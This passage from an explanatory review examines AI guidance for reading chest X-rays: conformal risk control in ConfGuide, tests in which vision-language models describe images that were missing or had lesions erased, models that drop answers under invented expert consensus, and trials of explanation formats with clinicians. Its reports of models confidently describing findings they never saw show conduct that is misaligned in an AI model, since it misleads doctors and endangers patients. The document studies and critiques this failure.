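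The two-sided format is meant to reduce anchoring. It resembles hypothesis-driven decision support, which offers evidence for and against each option without recommending any, but ConfGuide's arguments concern findings the system has already marked as present. Some evidence suggests that two-sided arguments help people. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants to judge a model's answers to hard exam questions. Participants were right 60.4% of the time when they saw arguments for and against the answer, compared with 53.8% when they saw only the answer. Each format had just 25 participants, and the questions involved no medical images.

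### How conformal risk control picks the threshold

The false negative rate of one X-ray is the share of its real findings that the filter drops:

false negative rate = real findings dropped ÷ real findings present.

Suppose the man with the cough has an enlarged heart and fluid around his lungs. If the filter flags the heart but drops the fluid, the rate is 1/2, even if it also flags five findings he doesn't have, because false alarms don't count. An X-ray with no real findings gets a rate of 0.

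Lowering the threshold can add findings to the list but never removes any, so it cannot raise the false negative rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) showed that without this property, the method can fail by an arbitrarily large margin.

The user first chooses a cap, α, on the average false negative rate. The procedure then tries a series of thresholds on n calibration X-rays and keeps the strictest one for which

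(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where L₁ to Lₙ are the false negative rates of the calibration X-rays at that threshold.

ConfGuide used 202 calibration X-rays and a cap of 0.45. At the chosen threshold their mean rate was 0.4336, so the rates add up to about 87.6, and

(87.6 + 1) ÷ 203 = 0.436,

which is below the cap.

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next patient's false negative rate, which is not yet known. If it were known, one could choose a threshold that kept the average over all 203 X-rays below the cap. Provided the new X-ray comes from the same pool as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 203, so its expected rate would equal that average. Since the rate is unknown, the procedure uses the worst possible value, 1, which can only make the threshold more cautious. This has little effect with 202 X-rays, but with nine it would use up 0.1 of the cap.

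The guarantee therefore holds regardless of the classifier's quality, but a poor classifier has to flag more findings to meet the cap.

### Results with simulated doctors

The test used 500 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, with 1,392 real findings among them. Two general vision-language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, played the doctor. Each decided on the flagged findings twice, once with only the X-ray and once with MedGemma's arguments as well:

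| | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone, every flag accepted | 24.9% | 65.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini without arguments | 40.8% | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini with arguments | 44.3% | 59.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without arguments | 32.0% | 62.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with arguments | 41.1% | 60.6% | 48.9% |

Banerjee and colleagues emphasise the gain of 14.7 points over the filter alone, but most of that comes from having a second model look at the X-ray. The arguments themselves added 3.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 6.6 for Qwen. Macro F1 rose by less than one point for both models.

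These gains may simply reflect the simulated doctors adopting MedGemma's opinion. MedGemma is a medical model, while the simulated doctors were smaller, general models, so they could improve by choosing whichever side it argued more strongly, without weighing the arguments themselves. A score for MedGemma's own decisions would help settle this, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also had no unaided baseline, because the filter had already narrowed the list in both conditions, so it did not show how the simulated doctors would have done with the X-ray and all 14 findings.

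Tiu and colleagues report that three unaided radiologists averaged an F1 of 61.9% over five common findings in the CheXpert test set, which gives a rough point of comparison. Over the same five findings, GPT-4o-mini with arguments averages 55.0% and Qwen 55.9%. Guidance that improves a model at that level may help a radiologist little.

### Where the arguments made decisions worse

With the arguments, each simulated doctor's F1 rose on eight findings, stayed the same on three and fell on three. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen both got worse on edema (fluid in the lung tissue). GPT-4o-mini also got worse on fractures and the label "no finding", and Qwen on pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and a small category of other conditions of the lung lining.

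The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how many flags GPT-4o-mini accepted, and how many of those were real:

| Finding | Real cases | Flagged by the filter | Accepted without arguments | Accepted with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 148 (113 real) | 121 (94 real) | 148 (113 real) |
| Partial lung collapse | 153 | 235 (127 real) | 161 (91 real) | 208 (122 real) |
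| Edema | 78 | 138 (63 real) | 128 (63 real) | 64 (31 real) |
| "No finding" | 62 | 435 (25 real) | 94 (17 real) | 228 (23 real) |

For edema, the arguments halved both the number of accepted flags and the number of real cases among them, so precision barely changed, from 49.2% to 48.4%. The model reported edema less often but was no better at recognising it. Qwen also accepted fewer real cases, 44 instead of 63, with almost the same precision. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to rare findings, but edema was not rare, appearing in 78 of the 500 X-rays.

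On enlarged hearts the arguments had the opposite effect. GPT-4o-mini rejected 27 of the filter's 148 flags without arguments and none with them, even though the arguments included a case against every flag. This raised its F1, since 19 of the 27 rejections had been mistakes, but it also meant that the outcome on this finding was exactly what the filter had proposed. Qwen accepted all 148 flags with or without arguments.

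The filter, an earlier step, failed on the "no finding" label. It flagged the label on 94% of the abnormal X-rays and 40% of the normal ones, which is the reverse of what it should do. This is probably because the classifier compares each label with its negation, which makes little sense for a label that is already negative. MedGemma then generated arguments for and against the presence of "no finding". With these arguments in its input, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted the label on 205 X-rays, compared with 77 without them.

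SLOG's surrogate could have learned that a certain kind of text about edema leads to wrong decisions, but in ConfGuide, somebody has to notice the problem and rewrite the instructions.

The only evidence from human users is a pilot in which two clinicians made 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report that ConfGuide helped the clinicians identify some findings correctly and failed to help with a minority of others, but give no figures. They acknowledge that reliable conclusions require a much larger study.

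### What the cap guarantees

Banerjee and colleagues introduce the cap as a guarantee that ConfGuide "won't overlook any likely present pathology". A cap of 0.45 is a much weaker guarantee, because it allows the filter to drop up to 45% of an X-ray's real findings on average. On the test set the filter dropped 43%, which is within the cap, as intended. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the cap at 0.10 in their examples of this kind of error.

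A stricter cap was available, but it would have left the filter with little to do:

| Cap | Mean false negative rate in calibration | Findings flagged per X-ray, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.093 | 11.6 |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.318 | 8.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.434 | 7.3 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.498 | 4.5 |

The researchers chose a cap of 0.45 because it lies in the longest range of caps over which the false negative rate stayed constant, which they took as a sign of stability. Stability is a reason to expect similar results on new X-rays, but it doesn't help decide how many misses a patient should accept. The table also shows a conflict in the design, because ConfGuide is meant to make guidance shorter, but short lists from this classifier leave out a lot.

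Using a single threshold for all findings is part of the problem. At that setting, the filter flagged pneumothorax on 311 X-rays, 8 of which showed it. It flagged support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on only 34 X-rays, although 261 contained one. The classifier's scores for different findings are evidently not on the same scale. A separate threshold for each finding might reduce misses without lengthening the list, though there would be very few calibration cases for setting the thresholds for rare findings.

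The cap is also an average over X-rays, so it doesn't limit how often the filter drops any one kind of finding. The filter dropped 487 of the 1,392 real findings in the test set, or 35%. This is less than the average of 43% because the average gives an X-ray with one finding as much weight as an X-ray with six. Support devices account for 228 of the 487, and a widened shadow in the middle of the chest for another 115. Most doctors would see a pacemaker without help, so the total overstates the danger. But the filter also dropped 38 enlarged hearts, 15 cases of edema and 8 of fluid around the lungs. If the man with the cough had been in the test set, his enlarged heart would have had about a one in four chance of never coming up for a decision.

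The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn, so a single set can fall short. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) examined this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* for conformal prediction, the simpler method that conformal risk control generalises. They aimed to include the right tissue type in 90% of cases. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations included it in less than 85% of cases, and with 200 images that shortfall disappeared. ConfGuide's 202 X-rays are therefore probably enough, as long as the hospital's patients resemble those in the calibration set. A hospital with different equipment or sicker patients would have to calibrate again.

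The cap applies to the list of flagged findings, not to the decisions. A decision maker who can only accept or reject what is on the list may miss more real findings but cannot recover those the filter dropped. Of the 565 real findings that GPT-4o-mini with arguments missed, the filter had already dropped 487, and the model rejected the other 78.

### Who selects what the doctor looks at

ConfGuide's decision maker formally makes the final decision, but the filter decides about half of the 14 questions beforehand, on average. The simulated doctors in the experiment could not restore a dropped finding, and a human under the same rules could not either. The model therefore makes the decision on those findings, and it gives no arguments that anyone could check.

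Restricting people's choices in this way can still improve their decisions. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects into 16 categories. A model shortened the list of categories for each picture. Some participants had to choose from the short list, while others could choose outside it. The restricted group was more accurate across the whole range of useful list lengths, which suggests that people who could overrule the list often did so when they shouldn't have.

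This result depends on conditions that chest X-rays don't share. Each picture had exactly one right answer, and the model alone was right 84.8% of the time compared with 76.0% for unaided people, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer. For chest X-rays, however, Tiu and colleagues found no significant difference between CheXzero and radiologists in average F1 over the five common findings.

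Restricting a person to a list of answers can harm individual cases even where it raises average accuracy. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. The clearest example is when the list leaves out the right answer that the person would have given. They used conformal risk control to cap this harm instead of the model's misses, and found that a lower cap can reduce accuracy. ConfGuide's cap counts a dropped finding the same whether the doctor would have overlooked it or caught it. Distinguishing the two would require doctors' unaided readings, which already exist for part of the CheXpert test set.

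The simplest repair would be to let the doctor restore dropped findings. The filter would then direct the doctor's attention without permanently ruling out any finding, although a doctor who trusts the list may rarely look beyond it. A more thorough change is to let the doctor write the initial list. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the expert first proposes a set of plausible answers, and the model then removes some and adds others. One limit controls how often the model removes a right answer that the expert included, and another controls how often it fails to add a right answer that the expert missed. When the first limit is tight, removing an answer requires stronger evidence, so the expert's judgement counts for more.

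Noorani and colleagues scored the resulting lists, not the decisions that people made from them. Their follow-up, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), extends the design to a conversation over several rounds. It tests this with a language model playing the human in a medical diagnosis task and with real people solving picture puzzles. Changing the two limits shifted people's accuracy in predictable ways. Both versions assume one right answer per case, so they would need adapting for X-rays, which can show several findings. For the man with the cough, such a system would start from what the doctor saw in the image, and it could drop an enlarged heart from the doctor's list only as often as the first limit allows.

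## Does the guidance describe what is in the image?

ConfGuide's filter selects which findings to pass on, but the doctor reasons about them from text that MedGemma writes. A doctor can check a bare output like "cardiomegaly present" against their own reading of the X-ray, even when the output is wrong. If the model instead writes that the heart spans 60% of the chest and bulges at its right border, it also supplies the observations, and a doctor who reasons correctly from invented observations will still reach the wrong diagnosis.

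A description can also be true without being based on the image. If a model has learned that bedside X-rays of very ill patients usually show fluid around the lungs, it could report fluid for all of them and usually be right. Such text can score well in experiments that rate only the resulting decisions, as those on SLOG and ConfGuide did, but it will be wrong for a patient who has no fluid.

### Descriptions of images that don't exist

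*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models on 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal results. The descriptions were not noticeably different from those the models wrote about real images. If an upload failed, a doctor could therefore receive a detailed report instead of an error message.

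The same researchers trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. It beat the average radiologist on that benchmark by more than 10%. High accuracy on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the image.

### Hiding the evidence

The masking test checks this more directly. Researchers black out the region of an X-ray where a radiologist has marked a finding, then ask the model the same question again. The answer should change if it depended on that region. They also black out a region of the same size elsewhere, because a black rectangle anywhere in the image can affect the model's answer.

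Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran this test on 452 X-rays as part of a study with 2,548 yes-or-no questions from the MIMIC-CXR family of datasets. They tested eight systems with publicly available weights: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and RAD-DINO, an image classifier that received only the X-ray. They also swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label for the finding. The table shows how many initially correct answers changed:

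| System | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden | X-ray with the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 48.4% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. The fifth vision-language model, Mistral Small 4, changed its answers about as often when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the same label as when the replacement had the opposite label. For the other four systems, between 66.5% and 93.7% of correct answers stayed correct after the masking.

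An unchanged answer after masking does not prove that a model ignored the image. Some findings extend beyond the marked rectangle, and of 120 rectangles, one radiologist judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other only 47. The radiologists also kept most of their own answers when they read 100 masked X-rays. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%, while the three vision-language models that used the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. The swap is stronger evidence, because a perfect reader would change every correct answer when the label reverses, and these models changed only about half.

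The results for enlarged hearts show how much the test depends on the finding. Gemma changed 48% of its correct answers when the heart was blacked out, while Qwen changed only 3%. The radiologists rated all the heart rectangles they checked as accurate, so poor marking does not explain Qwen's result. But a rectangle drawn around an enlarged heart shows how wide the heart is, even when it is blacked out.

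Two radiologists also read a balanced set of 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. They were right on 86.0% and 82.0% of them, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the eight systems. The four systems that used the image reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the X-rays that didn't show it. ConfGuide could have the same problem, since its arguments come from a larger MedGemma model. Grouping the systems by how they used the image gave the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

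### Erasing the lesion for the newest models

Larger commercial models do better on ordinary images but show a similar weakness. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine of them in November 2026. Instead of a black rectangle, the researchers used software that fills the lesion with plausible surrounding tissue. The 219 images with a lesion included colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and scans. Results for one model from each provider were:

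| Model | Correct when the lesion was present | Reported the lesion after its removal | Reported a lesion on unedited images without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

Across all nine models, the middle figure ranged from 41.1% to 61.6%. These models did use the lesion to some extent. When it was removed, they denied that a lesion was present or referred the case 27 to 47 percentage points more often than when the same edit was made elsewhere in the image.

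Some of the persistent reports may have been correct, because the software did not always remove every trace of the lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, found the lesion on 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 images they judged clear, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The sample was small, with one specialist per image type, but leftover traces cannot explain all of the reports. A cautionary prompt, higher image resolution and the highest reasoning setting did not eliminate the problem in the three models tested with them.

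When Gurram and colleagues replaced the image with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a lesion, and all returned a request for a better image. This looks like progress since *Mirage*, although the instructions in this test gave the models that option. The remaining problem is harder to notice because it arises when the image shows the right organ without the disease.

Most of this evidence concerns yes-or-no answers, but the problem also appeared in free text. In a small test with 36 open-ended requests, three of the commercial models again responded only partly to the lesion's removal.

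### Confidence and firmness are poor guides

Banerjee and colleagues suggested filtering uncertain guidance, but this works only if the model's confidence is informative. If a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 65 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points, or 0.30. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each level.

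Lotfinia and colleagues measured an error of 0.139 for RAD-DINO and 0.254 to 0.505 for the language systems. Average confidence in wrong answers was between 80.7% and 98.0%. Correct answers that depended on the marked region also had lower confidence than those that stayed correct when the region was masked, with averages of 82.3% and 93.5% for Qwen. A confidence filter could therefore remove some of the guidance that depends most on the visible evidence and keep text that doesn't.

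A doctor might instead challenge the model and see whether it holds its ground. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tried this with 60 image questions from the Italian state examination for physicians. A proprietary frontier model, which the paper does not name, received either the real image or a white placeholder of the same size. The researchers then either asked whether it was sure or falsely claimed that three specialists favoured another answer. The first challenge overturned the following shares of answers:

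| Challenge | Real image | White placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists | 94.4% | 98.1% |

A doctor could not tell from how easily an answer was overturned whether the model had been given the image. A second model gave up far fewer answers under the false consensus, but its rates were also similar with the image (34.2%) and without it (36.8%).

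The first model reported that the image was missing on 35 of the 60 questions but still answered 29 of them. On one question, it correctly said that it could not see a heart tracing. When asked if it was sure, it described an irregular rhythm in the blank image. After two more challenges, it wrote that it had tried to see something that might not be there, and then gave another answer.

### When the text outweighs the image

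In a hospital, the model often receives a referral note or earlier reports along with the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal. The models had to classify each case as normal or abnormal. In one condition, the researchers paired the X-ray with text from a patient with the opposite label and counted an answer as correct if it matched the X-ray:

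| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray and conflicting text | 18% | 17% |
| Text alone | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |

All eight models fell to between 17% and 34% when the text conflicted with the X-ray. When the researchers kept the text and swapped the X-ray instead, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still gave the answer that fitted the text 82% of the time. Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference.

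Following the text was reasonable in this test, since it was the more accurate source. But a doctor consults the model for a reading of the image. If the referral note wrongly states that the man with the cough has a normal heart, and the model repeats this as a description of his X-ray, the doctor will seem to have two sources that agree, when both statements come from the note. Whoever wrote the note then has more influence on the decision than either the doctor or the model appears to have.

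Restrepo and colleagues also added as many as five invented earlier reports, most of them about other parts of the body. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. Stronger models may ignore irrelevant text fairly well but still follow text that contradicts the image. Gurram and colleagues gave the newest models no patient history, so their results don't show whether this has changed.

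*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* found that general chat models invented findings in 81.4% of assessments without clinical context and 67.4% with it, so removing the text is not a simple remedy either. Accurate context can help a model interpret an image, but the model's description then partly reflects the context rather than the image.

### What a reader can detect

A doctor who has the X-ray can check whether the model's description of it is true, but someone who cannot see the image, such as a blind user, cannot. Even when the description is true, neither can tell from it whether the model derived it from the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about single outputs, so it compares answers given with and without the image.

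Clear writing does not help. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* assessed reports from five models and from radiologists in an emergency department:

| Source | Reports with hallucinations | Reports rated as clearly written |
|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 88.0% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 82.9% |
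| Radiologists | 0.1% | 78.1% |

The fifth model, MAIRA-2, hallucinated in 17.4% of its reports. MedVersa and Lingshu wrote more clearly than the radiologists but invented findings far more often. AIRead's result shows that a model can avoid a high rate of hallucination, but a reader could not have identified the safer system by its writing style.

Warnings are also unreliable. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten chat models about low back pain. The models included medical disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but in only 28% of answers about images. The image part had only five cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

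### Tying the text to the image

One remedy is to make the model show which part of the image each statement refers to. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, built ARIVE, which selects a region of the chest X-ray, describes it, continues with other regions and then writes the report. They compared four training methods using GREEN, a score that weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors:

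| Training | GREEN |
|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.335 |
| Reports with written reasoning | 0.314 |
| Reports with reasoning linked to regions | 0.320 |
| The same, with rewards for correct regions and findings (ARIVE) | 0.360 |

Written reasoning alone made the reports worse on this score, and linking it to regions recovered only part of the loss. Adding the rewards made the reports better than those from ordinary training. Reviewers found more faulty reports when they could read the region-linked reasoning, but they took longer. The marked regions show a doctor where to look, which makes a false statement easier to catch. They don't prove that the model based the statement on those regions, because a language model reconstructed the training reasoning from finished reports.

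Another remedy is to train the model to respond to changes in the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for answering correctly and for changing its answer when they swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy on 400 questions rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. But after training, the model gave the same answer to a scrambled image 70% of the time, up from 52%, so by this measure the more accurate model did not rely more on the image.

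Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions. In the main test, it reported a lesion in only 9.6% of the images where one had been erased, and it was correct on 84.9% of the images that had one. But on unedited colonoscopy images, it was no better than the model it started from at detecting which ones had a polyp. In another test, it missed pneumothorax on all 100 X-rays that showed it. Adding unedited images to the training helped. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, the new version found 62.1% of polyps, and for 99.1% of polyp-free images it either denied that there was a polyp or referred the image. The corresponding figures for Gemini 4 Argon were 71.6% and 81.0%, and the overall difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

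A separate program can also check the text before the doctor reads it. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, trained verifiers that compare a model's statement with the patient's radiology report and with a cited reference text. These verifiers accepted 23.9% of statements that the report contradicted, while verifiers trained without contradictions accepted 83.0%. This method needs an existing report, so it cannot check guidance for the first doctor to read an X-ray.

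Checks against the image itself avoid that limit. The program in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) predicts whether each reported finding is real and where it lies, then compares this with the report. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the masking test to check finished text. Its method, CLEAR, locates the image region for each phrase, disrupts that region, and asks the model to describe the image again. If the model still reports that the man's heart is enlarged after the heart region is disrupted, the doctor has a reason to measure the heart personally. The check can fail if CLEAR locates the wrong region.

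## Which form of guidance helps people catch the model's errors?

Software checks will miss some false statements, which the doctor then has to catch. The form of the guidance could make that easier or harder. For the man with the cough, the same model could output only "cardiomegaly present", rank several diagnoses, write out its reasoning, or colour the part of the X-ray that most affected its answer.

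Two experiments with medical participants compared forms of guidance. In one, written reasoning worked better, but in the other, written explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. The model also recommended an answer in both experiments, and people may respond differently to guidance when there is no answer to accept.

### A diagnosis, a list or a chain of reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. A case consisted of one or two CT or MRI images and a description of about 55 words, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One randomly chosen group worked unaided. The other three received advice from GPT-4,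 mistakes included, in one of these formats:

- a bare diagnosis with little or no explanation (63 words on average)
- a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each (209 words)
- step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis (189 words)

| Advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over the unaided group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
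| Ranked list | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the gain from reasoning was statistically significant. Reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). The groups had only 23 to 30 members, so differences in skill between them could have affected the results. After adjusting for experience, expertise and computer skills, Spitzer and colleagues report that reasoning still clearly beat no help, but its lead over the other two formats was no longer significant.

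They conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The following figures, which show how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, support this only in part:

| GPT-4's advice | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
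| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning overrode wrong advice 69.6% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis did so 69.4% of the time when the explanation behind it was also incorrect, and 75.0% when the explanation was correct. Seeing the reasoning therefore did not help radiologists catch more errors. It helped when the advice was right but the explanation was faulty, because radiologists then followed the advice more often. This reduces under-reliance, but it hardly suggests that they were checking each step.

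These rates are based on few errors, as GPT-4 was wrong on four cases when it gave its reasoning and on five when it gave only a diagnosis. Any answer that matched GPT-4's was also counted as following its advice, because nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the advice.

The ranked list did worst, although doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop considering others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. A radiologist who trusted the ranking less could have found it there.

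### Better advice or better reasoning?

One patient had a painful, long-blind eye, a mass behind it and tumours elsewhere in her body. She had a melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not mention melanoma, while its step-by-step version identified a melanoma that had spread from the eye. The two groups of radiologists therefore received advice about her that differed in content as well as form.

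This happened because asking a language model to reason step by step can also improve its answers. With reasoning, GPT-4 got one more case right than with the bare diagnosis. Suppose everyone who saw the wrong diagnosis missed that case, while 91% of those who saw the right one got it. That case alone would raise the group's average by

0.91 ÷ 20 = 4.6 percentage points,

out of a total lead of 7.2. This is a rough ceiling, because some radiologists would have rejected the wrong diagnosis and found the right one themselves. The remaining 2.6 points could easily be chance.

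Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a regression that took into account whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still 1.66 times as high with reasoning as with a bare diagnosis (95% interval 1.10 to 2.49). At that ratio, a radiologist with a two in three chance of being right with a bare diagnosis would have about a 77% chance with reasoning. But the regression compares errors that GPT-4 made on different cases, and some wrong diagnoses are easier to spot than others.

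They also looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. The percentages they report imply eight such cases. Unaided radiologists were right 77.6% of the time on these cases, compared with 89.6% for those with a bare diagnosis, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list, so reasoning no longer led to the highest accuracy. Accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right on all eight, in which case this comparison cannot show which format best helps radiologists catch its mistakes.

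A third analysis adjusted for decision time, the length of the advice, and the length of the radiologists' answers. The gain from step-by-step reasoning over no help fell from 12.2 points to 4.6 (1.0 to 8.1), and the ranked list became 4.8 points worse than no help. A hospital that adopts step-by-step reasoning also gets the extra text and reading time, so the unadjusted 12.2 points is closer to the total effect of this form of advice in the experiment. The adjusted figure is more relevant to whether the content of the reasoning matters apart from its length.

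GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so a format could raise people's accuracy by making them follow the model more often, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment ran in late 2025 with a GPT-4 version from early 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, but their reasoning might also be more convincing when they are wrong.

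### Heat maps and sentences on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) kept the advice the same and varied only the explanation. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays, but they were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the model named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged it not present, maybe present or definitely present. The model was right in 70% of cases.

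Every participant worked through 20 X-rays under each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different model, but the same image classifier produced all the advice.

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Kayser and colleagues used a common method called Grad-CAM. The classifier first condenses the X-ray into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with 1,024 numbers, called features. Grad-CAM then works out how much the score for pneumonia would change if each feature became slightly stronger, and averages this over the grid to get a weight for that feature. The heat in a cell is

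max(0, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄f₁₀₂₄),

where each f is the strength of a feature in that cell and each w is the feature's weight. The software stretches the 49 values over the X-ray as a coloured layer.

The result is coarse and marks a place without giving a reason. If the model reported an enlarged heart in the man with the cough, a bright patch over the heart would show the doctor where to look but not whether the heart was too wide.

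A language module trained on sentences from radiology reports generated the written explanations. It received the image features and the finding the model had already chosen, then described the evidence for that finding. It therefore never compared diagnoses, and if the model had chosen wrongly, the explanation still supported the wrong finding.

### When a sound explanation supports a wrong answer

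Three radiologists judged whether the model's advice was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was factually correct. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating into better and worse halves. This gives four combinations:

| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | Revealing: the flaws can expose the error | Misleading: accurate details make the error credible |
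| Model is right | Confusing: the flaws cast doubt on a right answer | Convincing: accurate details support a right answer |

In the misleading combination, a text can accurately describe a shadow at the base of a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, so an accurate description of the image does not guarantee safe guidance. Explanations helped people when their quality matched the correctness of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing combinations.

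Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. On wrong advice, people who saw only a text explanation were 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only a heat map. When wrong advice came with a better explanation, text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than no explanation did.

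Text instead helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. People were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both together. Overall, they agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The accuracy of the text also affected their decisions less than the accuracy of the heat maps did. The simplest interpretation is that text made people agree with the model more often, whether or not the model was right.

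The effect of text guidance on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is wrong 30% of the time, a loss of 7.3 points on wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points, and a gain of about 3.1 points on right advice would cancel that. If the model were wrong only 5% of the time and both effects stayed the same size, text would raise overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. But people would still be just as likely to miss each error, and catching errors is the main reason to have a doctor review the advice.

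The combination of text and a heat map did best where the quality of the explanation matched the advice:

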